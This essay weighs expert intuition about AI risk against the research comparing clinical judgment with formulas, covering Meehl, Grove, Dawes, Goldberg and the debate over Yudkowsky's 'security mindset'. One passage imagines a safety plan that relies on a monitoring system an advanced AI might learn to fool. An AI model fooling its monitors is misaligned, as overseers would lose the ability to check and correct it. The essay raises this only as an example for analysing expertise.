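# Clinical versus actuarial prediction and what it implies for expert intuition about AI risk

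## The claim of expertise that cannot be put into words

Psychologists have long compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which an expert forms an overall impression from the facts of a case, and actuarial prediction, in which someone puts the same facts through a fixed formula. Sociologists were making this comparison for parole decisions in the 1920s, and the psychologist Paul Meehl made it famous with a book in 1954. The results have mostly been unfavorable to the experts. They are relevant to any field where people act on an expert's judgment and the expert cannot fully explain the reasons for it.

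Suppose an AI researcher reads a company's plan for keeping a powerful system under control and says it will fail. Asked why, she gives two or three reasons but admits that they don't fully explain her confidence. She says that after years of this work she can simply see it. An engineer with as much experience thinks the fears are overblown, and he can't fully explain how he knows either. A funder or regulator can't believe both of them, but ignoring both would discard whatever their experience taught them, so the funder or regulator has to decide how much weight to give each judgment.

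The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the usual term, tacit knowledge, for what a person shows in actions or judgments but cannot fully state. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example that most people can pick out an acquaintance in a crowd without being able to say which features they go by. He also noted that police forces had begun showing witnesses collections of noses and mouths to choose from, which helped them convey much that they had been unable to describe. People who cannot put their knowledge into words may therefore only be unable to do so without help. Tacit judgments can also be wrong, since a witness who cannot say how she recognises a man may have identified the wrong person.

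### The security mindset

In arguments about AI, people who claim tacit skill often call it the "security mindset", a term from computer security. The security writer Bruce Schneier illustrated it in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with a toy ant farm. The box holds no ants, only a card on which the buyer writes an address so that the company can mail some. Schneier's friend was surprised that ants come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He argued that engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security people think about how to make it fail. He added that a technical subject such as cryptography is "far easier" to teach than this habit of mind.

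That remark is milder in context, though it has long been cited as evidence that the habit is a gift. Schneier wrote that he had only "speculated" about how much of it is innate, then immediately praised an undergraduate course at the University of Washington that was trying to teach it. Students there posted security reviews of everyday things. One described how she had collected her car from a dealership after a service just by giving her last name, and considered how a thief could exploit that. Near the end of the piece, Schneier wrote that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to look at the world as an attacker would.

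Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made the stronger claim in MIRI's 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Coral, a security professional, tells Amber, a philanthropist, that the security mindset is "not entirely effable". She divides it into "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, and a deeper, rarer half, which means guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

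Coral uses passwords as an example. A computer that checks passwords needs something to check them against, most obviously a file of all the passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker will read the file, so he hides it in a protected part of the disk. Then he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. Amber likes this, because the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why he doesn't hide seven keys in seven places. Her answer is that the thefts are not independent, because an attacker who can read one hidden part of the disk can probably read the rest the same way.

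The deeper solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer instead stores a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what he types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets nothing that the login page will accept. The designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the file, although Coral would still protect it as a second line of defence.

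Amber follows all of this, so the reasons for a good security idea can be put into words once somebody has had it. Coral says she cannot pass on the ability to have such ideas, and she compares herself to a mathematician trying to explain why one route to a proof looks more promising than another. When Amber asks how to train the deeper half, Coral suggests writing down the story behind one's belief that a system is safe and checking every factual assumption in it. Amber's first attempt goes wrong at once, and Coral concedes that her advice has left out the important parts. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a former security consultant similarly wrote that he finds flaws by intuition and aesthetics and works out the attack scenarios afterwards, though the scenarios are still true.

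This makes the AI researcher's case harder to interpret than it first appears. Coral could identify a flaw in the password file example that a stranger could check, but the researcher is convinced there is a flaw and can identify only part of it, or none. Anyone can assess the dialogue's own advice about AI without having the talent that produced it. The advice is that a programmer should not rely on a guess about how fast a system might improve itself, and should build it to stop and wait for approval after a set amount of improvement, however quickly that happens.

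### Talent, training and the replies

The sharpest reply on LessWrong came from John_Maxwell, who had just taken a course in computer security. He was willing to believe that some qualities are innate, but he called the evidence in Yudkowsky's dialogue that this is one of them "pretty thin". He pointed out that Schneier's remark leads directly into praise for a course. He reported that exam scores in his own class had a single peak, whereas a skill that people either have or lack might produce two.

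The exam scores prove little. An exam tests what the course taught, which may not be the deeper half of the mindset. Scores from two distinct groups can also form a single peak. If the groups are equal in size and each has bell-shaped scores with the same spread, the combined scores show two peaks only when the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. But the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky's side. In a comment under his sequel of the same year, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a defender who had discussed it with him before publication agreed that he "hasn't given much evidence" that the mindset is often untrainable. The defender thought Yudkowsky had meant to present the hypothesis and report his current thinking, without defending it in detail. In the first dialogue, Coral allows that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice", so the claim is less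 absolute than the critics made it sound.

Five years later Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He described the ability to notice such problems unprompted as "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he did not know how to train into others. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), an item-by-item response to the list, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky had already trained it into him. Mowshowitz wrote that he once had no security mindset at all and had acquired at least some over the years through Yudkowsky's examples. He suspected that few people had seriously tried to teach it.

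This is one man's report on himself, and nobody tested him before and after. If it is accurate, it counts against the idea that the skill is inborn, but the skill may still be impossible to put into words, because people use examples to teach what they cannot reduce to rules.

Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in the same list, *AGI Ruin*. He says that the ability to write the document from scratch, without prompting, is what makes someone his peer, and he treats the fact that nobody else had done so as a sign of how rare that ability is. One reader replied with five further safety concerns "off the top of my head". Yudkowsky encouraged him to keep going, and said that he had been trying to list more central difficulties than those. Another commenter observed that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central. The exchange shows that other people could notice problems too, but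 it left the two sides disagreeing about how important each problem was, and listing problems doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### Three claims that travel together

A person who appeals to a security mindset in an argument about AI may be claiming that the skill exists, that nobody can put it into words, or that others should defer to those who have it, and each claim needs separate evidence.

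It is easy to believe that the skill exists in computer security, where everyone can see that a break-in has happened. The skill may not carry over to plans for AI systems that nobody has built yet. That depends partly on whether people working on AI get the kind of feedback that trains intuition.

The claim that nobody can put this skill into words is at best half true. John_Maxwell's course taught a list of principles, including "least privilege" (giving each part of a system only the access it needs) and "default deny" (refusing whatever nobody has expressly allowed), and he thought Yudkowsky did readers a disservice by calling such principles platitudes. He guessed that professionals absorb many such rules from examples without noticing. The skill would then be tacit in Polanyi's sense but still partly recoverable, as in the example of the witnesses and the noses. Being hard to state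 also doesn't make a judgment more credible, since moods and prejudices are hard to justify in words too.

The claim that outsiders should defer to these experts is the one with practical consequences, and it has the weakest support. MIRI's dialogue advises ordinary programmers to have a professional check their reasoning, "and then actually listen". In the sequel, Coral says that people with the mindset can tell who lacks it, while everyone else struggles to tell who has it, so companies hire impressive people who talk a great deal about risk and safety. If she is right, outsiders cannot follow the advice, because they don't know which professional to listen to. The worried researcher and the unworried engineer will both claim to see what the other misses. Amber asks Coral how she knows that she is not fooling herself. Coral answers mostly by warning against excessive modesty, and tells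 readers who think they can feel the difference between deep and shallow ideas to try producing some of their own. That may be sound advice for a student, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whom to trust.

Elsewhere Coral does better, by offering evidence that an outsider can check. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber doubts that so many able people could neither learn the skill quickly nor find advisers who have it. Rather than ask Amber to trust her, Coral points to websites that require capital letters and digits, and so accept "Password1!" but reject a long phrase of ordinary words that is much harder to guess. A commenter on the sequel also described a medical equipment company whose security chief, a former developer, spent some years hiring consultants and going to hacker conferences until he could judge the consultants' work. It is a single anecdote, but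 it suggests that outsiders can learn to recognise a skill, given time and money.

### How to test a judgment without an explanation

The psychologists' comparison of clinical and actuarial prediction can test experts who cannot explain their judgments, because it requires them only to make predictions that can be checked against what happened. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets out the two terms as Meehl used them, and most of the argument about expert intuition depends on distinguishing them.

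The *criterion* is the outcome to be predicted, such as whether a paroled prisoner will break the conditions of release or whether a student will do well in law school. A *cue* is any piece of information used to predict it, such as the prisoner's age or the student's grades. *Clinical judgment* means combining the cues in one's head by a procedure that nobody has fully specified. The word "clinical" comes from Meehl's profession, but the term also covers parole boards, admissions committees and AI researchers. *Mechanical prediction* combines the cues by a fully specified procedure, so the same inputs always give the same answer. *Actuarial prediction* is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on recorded frequencies of past outcomes, as an insurer's tables are. A rule that grants a tax credit below a certain income is mechanical but not actuarial, because it isn't based on records of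 past cases.

Meehl also insisted on separating the kind of data from the way of combining it. A formula can use an interviewer's impression of a patient's face if the interviewer records it in a form the formula can take. In his comparison, the expert and the formula work from the same information, so an expert who predicts less accurately is worse at combining it. That expert may still be the only person who could have seen what was in the patient's face. The researcher with the doomed safety plan is both gathering information and combining it. She notices that the plan relies on a monitoring system that the AI might learn to fool, and she somehow arrives at near certainty that the plan will fail. Evidence about how well she notices such problems is not evidence about how well she predicts whether a plan will fail, or vice versa.

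Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and, as Recht reports, thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. The comparison therefore applies to whether a plan will fail, but not to how it might fail.

Meehl concluded in 1954 that statistical prediction would never do worse than clinical prediction, and later reviews have largely supported him. The earliest study he found was published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess collected 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added the scores, giving every factor equal weight. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Adding up the scores makes the method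 mechanical, and estimating a man's chance of reoffending from the record of earlier men with his score makes it actuarial.

Those are the extremes, where any useful score looks most accurate. Burgess also compared his method with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had come before the board. In this comparison, he predicted success for every man with at least ten favourable factors and a violation for the rest. The figures, as Recht reports them, are the share of each kind of prediction that proved correct.

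| | Men expected to keep parole | Men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

About half the men Burgess's score marked as likely violators kept their parole, and in each column the better psychiatrist equalled the score or came within a point of it. But neither psychiatrist was better in both columns, and both could answer "uncertain" about men they found hard to classify, while the score had to classify everyone.

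## What happened when experts were compared with formulas

Burgess's psychiatrists could skip the hard cases, and skipping them makes an expert look more accurate than she is. In a fair comparison, the expert and the formula predict the same cases from the same cues, and researchers check both against the same criterion. They also test the formula on cases that weren't used to build it.

### The rules of a fair test

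In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) excluded comparisons in which only the expert could abstain. If "maybe" clearly meant moderate confidence, they kept the study and scored the answers on a three-point scale.

The percentages of correct predictions also depend on the cutoff, so neither the figure for predicted successes nor the figure for predicted violations measures skill by itself. For Burgess's score, Meehl's 1954 book gives 76% correct among predicted successes and 69% among predicted violations, while Recht gives 86% and 51%. A lower cutoff for predicting success would move the percentages from Recht's toward Meehl's, because the score would mark fewer men as violators and be right about a larger share of them, but more of the eventual violators would be among the predicted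 successes.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) acknowledges that researchers have often broken Meehl's rule that both sides should work from the same data, usually by letting the expert see more than the formula used. This doesn't undermine the formula's wins, because a lack of information can't explain why the expert lost. But when the expert wins, it's unclear whether she combined the facts better or had better facts. Dawes and colleagues found no study that gave the formula all the expert's information and more.

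In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy, and a staff meeting judged the results after treatment. Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions influenced these judgments, which would have inflated the staff's measured accuracy. Even so, averaged over the 343 patients, the staff were right about 45% of the time, while a scale that added up 30 ratings was right about 81% of the time. Many of those ratings were vague impressions of the patient's character, of the kind psychiatrists made every day.

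The last condition guards against overfitting. A formula fitted to one group of people captures chance patterns in that group along with real ones, and the chance patterns don't recur in other groups.

*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from Meehl's book, describes a crude index that had a correlation of 0.62 with the outcomes its makers had fitted it to, but 0.52 with the outcomes of 47 new cases. (A correlation of 0 means that predictions and outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they line up perfectly.) Burgess's score was less exposed to this kind of drop because it used equal weights.

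### Sarbin's freshmen

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published a comparison that meets most of these conditions and gives the experts an advantage. It covered 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in the autumn of 1939. The outcome to be predicted was their first-quarter grades.

A clerk made the mechanical predictions, which required no judgment about the students. For each student, he put two numbers, high school class rank and college aptitude test score, into an equation derived from an earlier group of students.

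Five counsellors at the university made the clinical predictions. Four had doctorates, and all had considerable experience advising students. Each student saw one counsellor, who had the clerk's two numbers, further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and another interviewer's notes. The counsellor also had an eight-page form on which the student had described such things as hobbies, books in the home and whether there was a quiet place to study. The counsellor then interviewed the student before classes began and predicted the student's grades on an eight-point scale.

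| Correlation with first-quarter grades | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Two-variable equation | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The two methods tied for the women, but the equation did better for the men. In his book, Meehl reports no significant difference between the methods, while Grove and Meehl call the men's result significant. The earlier reading looks safer, because with only 73 men, a gap of 0.10 would be significant only if the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the clerk's.

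Sarbin's study is therefore weak evidence that the equation was better, but stronger evidence that the interviews and eight-page forms added little. The counsellors had both of the numbers the clerk used and could have copied his method. What they also learned from documents and from meeting the student did not visibly improve their accuracy.

### Meehl's 1954 review

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies of this kind, depending on how strictly he judged their relevance. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinician's or better. A critic showed a year later that the remaining study's statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl say it should have counted as a tie.

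The book describes two other studies of college grades that resemble Sarbin's. In one, fourteen counsellors, all graduate students in psychology or education, predicted the first-year grades of 543 students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. A two-variable equation had a significantly smaller average error than the counsellors did. Eleven counsellors did worse than the equation and three did better, though none of the three by a significant margin. The counsellors also tended to predict higher grades than the students earned.

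The other study came from Harvard in 1936. Three members of the freshman dean's office predicted the grades of 100 students. They used the same two kinds of number as the equation, plus letters of recommendation, a list of activities and the student's reasons for choosing Harvard. All four sets of predictions correlated with actual grades in the 0.60s. The equation came second to one member of the dean's office, by a margin too small to mean much with 100 students.

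That result concerns the average expert, but a funder deciding whom to trust about AI would rather have the best researcher's opinion. Meehl took this objection seriously. He complained that the clinician in these studies was "a shadowy figure" whose skill nobody had described, and only five of the studies scored the clinicians separately. But he doubted that using the best clinician in each study would change the overall tally much. He also pointed out that someone will come first even in a group of equally mediocre guessers. To show that the top scorer is really better, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether that person keeps winning.

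Meehl's conclusion in the book is more guarded than the flat rule people remember him for. He thought Sarbin's earlier sweeping generalisation in favour of formulas was premature. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training or schooling, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Some tested a formula on the same people used to fit it, which favours the formula. However, more than half of the studies that combined several variables used weights that someone had simply chosen or had set by another suboptimal method, which works against it.

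### The review of 136 studies

Forty years later William Grove led a much larger review. He and his colleagues looked for every study in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or health and reported the accuracy of at least one human judgment and one mechanical prediction. They found 136 studies. The experts included psychologists, social workers, parole boards, admissions committees and medical specialists, and they predicted everything from diagnoses and violence to the bankruptcy of firms.

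The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, and a study with dozens of them could have dominated the overall result. In their 1996 version, Grove and Meehl therefore counted each study once. They paired every clinical prediction in a study with every mechanical one, measured the difference in accuracy for each pair, and used the median. To compare hit rates with correlations, they converted both to a common scale on which zero means equal accuracy and a positive number means the formula was more accurate.

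They treated a difference of less than 0.1 in either direction as a tie. They call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but it corresponds to about 9 or 10 percentage points in hit rate, as when an expert is right 50% of the time and a formula 60%. For correlations, it is the difference between 0.50 and 0.57.

By this measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were near ties and 8 favoured the expert. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. They defined the effect slightly differently there and counted 63 studies for the formula, 65 near ties and 8 for the expert.

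The formula did at least as well as the expert in 128 of the 136 studies, and the expert did at least as well as the formula in 73, which is more than half. The true share of ties may be higher, because the reviewers had to leave out studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly" and gave no figures. But if the methods were equally good and differed only by chance, the studies with a clear winner should have split about evenly, whereas 63 favored the formula and 8 favored the expert.

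Grove and Meehl found no field where experts do better than formulas, though they had hoped to find one. The eight studies in which experts did better had no subject or profession in common, but in seven of them the expert had data that the formula lacked.

Training and experience made little or no difference to how well experts did against formulas. *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (Bishop and Trout, 2005) describes one example, a study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. Goldberg asked 29 judges to say from the scores on a personality test whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Thirteen judges were experienced psychologists with doctorates and sixteen were students. The psychologists did no better than the students, and the 29 judges' accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. A rule that added three of the test scores, subtracted two others and compared the result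 with 45 was right 70% of the time.

Having more data than the formula didn't generally help the experts either, and the formula's lead was larger in studies where they had interview data. In Grove's full analysis, that lead averaged 0.224 in those studies and 0.070 in the others, or roughly 22 and 7 percentage points of hit rate near the middle of the range. The studies covered different problems, so something other than the interviews may explain part of the gap. However, Bishop and Trout cite studies in which people judged candidates less accurately from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone, which suggests that the interviews themselves explain some of it.

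This is awkward for the AI researcher who says that outsiders would share her alarm if they had spent as long as she has talking to the people who build these systems. She may have learned a great deal from those conversations, but she may also give too much weight to the vivid impressions they left, and she would have trouble telling the difference herself.

### Was the contest rigged?

The psychologist Robert Holt disputed Meehl's conclusion from the 1950s to the 1980s. He argued, among other things, that researchers had designed the studies in ways that favoured the formula. This objection is worth taking seriously, partly because Meehl co-wrote the 1996 review of a controversy he had done the most to start.

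Grove's analysis rebuts much of the objection that the studies handicapped the experts. Experienced judges didn't close the gap, as they should have if the problem was that the studies recruited novices. If the problem was too little information, experts with more of it should have done better. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the 136 studies and never had less, so the known bias in information favoured them.

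A statistical analysis of finished studies can't correct for which questions researchers chose to study. These comparisons need many similar cases, an outcome that somebody can record, and cues that fit on a form. Grades and parole violations suit the method well. The studies couldn't detect the skill of an expert who is good at problems that lack these features. Holt's side could still be right about such problems, but nobody has demonstrated expert skill on them, and the absence of tests isn't evidence of it.

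### Hiring, admissions and parole

Later reviews have mostly agreed with Grove. Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of research in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* and again found statistical methods more accurate. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues looked only at decisions about employees and students, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They matched the information available to the experts and the formulas as far as they could, and never let a formula use information the expert had not seen. The figures are average correlations between predictions and outcomes.

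| Criterion | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though the experts in these studies knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The other rows need more caution. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for overfitting, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five criteria, although the experts never moved ahead. Several samples are tiny. In one, with 38 students, faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. The reviews also share some studies, including Sarbin's, so their results are not independent.

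A formula can predict better than experts and still predict badly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, in which an interviewer met each prisoner and made a recommendation to the parole board. The board followed the recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions. The interviewers also rated each man's prospects and the risk that he would commit further crimes. About a quarter of the men released failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings barely predicted which ones. The highest correlation between the ratings and any of the outcomes was 0.06. A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations in the past year had a correlation of 0.22.

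The formula predicted better even though the interviewers had those background facts too. But a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. Much of what decides whether a man returns to prison happens after the prediction, such as which old friends he runs into in his first days out. The study is a reason to distrust the interviewers' confidence, but it doesn't justify confidence in the formula's prediction about a particular man.

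### Doctors and diagnostic rules

The best evidence in favor of expert judgment comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule assessed the same patients for the same condition, such as blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis or malaria. The studies tested every rule on a different population from the one used to develop it, which is a demanding test.

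For each method, the researchers recorded how many patients it cleared of the illness and how many of those patients had it, rather than a single accuracy score. Both figures matter because a rule could avoid missing any cases by clearing nobody, but then it would spare no one a test. In 46 comparisons, no rule beat the doctors on both measures.

In five of the comparisons, the doctors could see the rule's result. In the other 41, the rule did better on one measure and no worse on the other in 7, and the doctors did so in 14, which is far from the 63 to 8 split. There was no clear difference in 16, and each side was better on one measure in 4.

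Many of the differences come from caution more than from skill. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung, the doctors cleared 67% of the patients, and 3.0% of those they cleared had a clot. The rule cleared 24%, and 1.3% of those had a clot. Its designers had set a very low threshold for suspecting a clot, so which method is preferable depends on how one weighs a missed clot against many unnecessary scans. In another study of lung clots, with 1,038 patients, the doctors were simply better. They cleared 43% of the patients, and 7.6% of those had a clot, while one of the rules cleared 26%, and 13.0% of those had a clot.

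The studies have serious weaknesses. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, and the biases don't all favour the same method. Researchers who calculated a rule's result afterwards may have known who was ill, which would help the rule. In some studies of ankles and sore throats, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray or a throat swab anyway, so they risked little by declaring someone healthy. The ankle rules looked much better in a randomised trial in France, where decisions had consequences. Doctors who used the rules X-rayed 79% of patients, while doctors who relied on their own judgment X-rayed 99.6%. Many of the apparent ties also come from small samples. One ankle study had 18 patients and three fractures, too few to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

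Even so, the review is evidence against the general claim. The doctors had examined the patients and so had information the rule lacked, and a defender of formulas can say that the rule would have done better with whatever the doctors noticed. But a hospital has to choose between the doctor who has seen the patient and the rule as it exists. Doctors in an emergency department also find out fairly soon whether many of their diagnoses were right. A parole interviewer may never hear what happened to the man he recommended, and a researcher who predicts an AI catastrophe gets even less feedback.

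### Why a tie matters

About half of Grove's studies were near ties, and so were many of the medical comparisons. That is a respectable result for an ordinary professional. A counsellor who predicts grades as well as an equation is doing the job competently, and she can do other things for a student that the equation can't.

The result is worse for someone who claims special insight. A researcher who says she can see that a safety plan will fail, beyond any reasons she can give, is claiming to know something from experience that isn't in the listed facts. If she does, and also uses the listed facts sensibly, she should beat a formula that uses only those facts. When she merely equals it, either she lacks the extra insight or her other errors cancel out what she gains from it. In both cases, a person deciding how far to defer to her could get the same accuracy from the formula, usually at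 lower cost.

An expert who only ties with a formula may still have something to add. The two can each be right 70% of the time but go wrong on different cases, and then a sensible mixture could beat both. The obvious way to combine them is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her improve on it. Researchers have tried this in a few settings, with poor results. In a study of brain damage that Bishop and Trout describe, a formula correctly identified 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction, while groups of clinicians working from the same test results identified at most 63%. Clinicians who also saw the formula's answers reached at most 75%, a large improvement but still worse than if they had copied the formula.

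The philosophers Bishop and Trout defend the strongest form of the practical conclusion. They hold that a well-tested formula is at least as reliable as an expert with the same evidence, and typically more so, and that people should therefore rely on the formula. They accept that there are exceptions. They also anticipate the objection that experts lose only because a formula can't use the subtle, unquantified things that a person picks up. They repeat Meehl's point that a formula can use an impression once it is recorded, and they add that experts who had such extra evidence have repeatedly lost anyway.

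They also aren't much troubled that nobody can fully explain why simple formulas do so well, because nobody can fully explain how experts reach their judgments either. Between two unexplained methods, they prefer the one "with a better track record". The medical results show that "typically more reliable" is too strong for diagnosis, at least when the doctor has examined the patient. But an expert who can't give her reasons will still find their argument from performance hard to answer, because a track record is the only other support she could offer. The argument also applies to formulas, since someone who makes up a scoring rule for AI risk and has never checked it against outcomes has no track record to set against the researcher's intuition.

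## Why crude formulas keep up with experts

Many of the formulas that beat experts were derived from records of earlier cases. An expert who seldom learns how her cases turned out has nothing comparable to learn from, which could explain why she does worse than these formulas even if she weighs the facts well. It would not explain why formulas that psychologists made without any outcome data also often match or beat experts.

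### A formula made from the expert's own judgments

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagined a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to kill himself. The psychologist can note the caller's sex, education, past attempts and access to a weapon, but he only occasionally learns what happened to anyone. In the example, his ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth, and Goldberg asked whether anyone could raise that figure without collecting data on outcomes. The psychologist gets tired, bored and ill, so he rates the same facts differently on different days. These fluctuations only lower his accuracy, so removing them should raise it.

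To remove them, a researcher takes a large batch of the psychologist's past ratings and finds the weighted sum of the cues that best reproduces them. The weights describe how much each cue moves his ratings on average. The researcher then applies this formula to each new case and uses its answer in place of the psychologist's. Such a formula is called a model of the judge, and the procedure is also known as bootstrapping, which means something unrelated in statistics. The model keeps his general policy but drops the effects of his bad days, along with any subtlety that a weighted sum can't express. Building one requires no data on outcomes, so a funder could do it with an AI researcher's ratings of safety plans before any plan had failed.

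Goldberg tried this on the 29 judges from his study of neurotic and psychotic patients. The task should have suited the judges, because psychologists then believed that the personality test's meaning lay in the pattern formed by its eleven scales, which a weighted sum would miss. The average judge's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the judge they came from, and none of the other four lost by more than about 0.01.

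The gain is small, but it remained when Goldberg checked for overfitting. He built each model from only 86 of the patients and compared it with the judge on the other 775, and the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

Averaging the judges' ratings worked even better. The mean of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that mean correlated only 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the fluctuations, so the model had little left to remove and lost some of what the group knew. Goldberg suggested that pooling several judges may generally work better than modelling one, though it takes more work because every judge has to see every case. He also looked for a way to identify the best judge without knowing the outcomes, but found no reliable method. The judges whose ratings followed a formula most closely were no more accurate than the others.

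Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, knew of one published exception. The accounting researcher Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and models of their judgments classified 72% correctly, a small but statistically significant difference. In Libby's analysis, 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat their officers. The officers' apparent advantage therefore came partly from a poor choice of scale. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, and that only nine of the 43 officers did better.

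### Weights chosen at random

Dawes, who later wrote the 1993 review with Faust and Meehl, at first explained these results much as Goldberg did. He thought that experts follow valid principles poorly and that the formula extracts those principles. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote of this explanation, "I was wrong." If a model succeeds because it contains an expert's valid policy, the expert's weights should work better than weights chosen without thought. He had asked a research assistant to test this.

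The assistant first standardised each cue, so that one unit meant the same spread on every cue. He set each cue's direction in advance, so that a higher score always pointed toward the outcome. Then he drew the size of each weight at random from a bell curve, dropping any minus signs. He made 10,000 such formulas for each data set. Dawes also tried unit weights, which give every standardised cue the same weight. Dawes called all these formulas "improper", because nobody had chosen the weights to fit the outcomes. The 1979 paper gives these average correlations with the outcome.

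| Criterion | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Unit weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
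| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The first row is Goldberg's study. In the next two rows, graduate students predicted the first-year graduate grades of 90 psychology students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. The fourth row compares an admissions committee's ratings with what the faculty later thought of the students. Its formulas used admissions test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college. In the last row, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after each attempt.

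Random weights beat the judges in four rows and tied in the fifth. Random weights generally did about as well as the models of the judges, and unit weights did better than either in every row. So the judges' own weights added little or nothing to a formula once somebody had set the direction of each weight. Dawes admitted in 1972 that he wasn't quite ready to give up the idea that a model distils the essence of an expert.

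The evidence is narrower than the five rows suggest. Two rows use the same students and grades, and the judges who predicted those grades were graduate students, who may know a lot about graduate school but don't select applicants for a living. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. Dawes also checked whether the averages hid a few brilliant judges. Five of Goldberg's 29 judges beat unit weights, but none beat the weights fitted to outcomes. None of the Illinois judges beat unit weights.

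### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose two standardised cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated. One person scores each case as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y. They disagree about which cue matters more, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.80. (The covariance of the two scores is 2 + 2 = 4 and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, which gives 4/5.) If a third person weights the cues equally and uses X + Y, the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.95 with each of the other two sets.

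The agreement is closer when the cues are positively correlated, as they often are in practice. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two lopsided scores correlate at 0.93 with each other, and the equally weighted score correlates at 0.98 with each of them. A student with high test scores tends to have high grades too, so she will usually rank near the top under any sensible weighting.

Any weighted sum's correlation with the outcome equals its correlation with the best weighted sum times the best sum's correlation with the outcome, so the accuracy lost by using other weights is easy to calculate. Suppose X + 2Y is the best formula for two unrelated cues and correlates 0.50 with the outcome. Unit weights (X + Y) then reach 0.47. Dawes describes this as a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy hardly changes as the weights vary around their best values.

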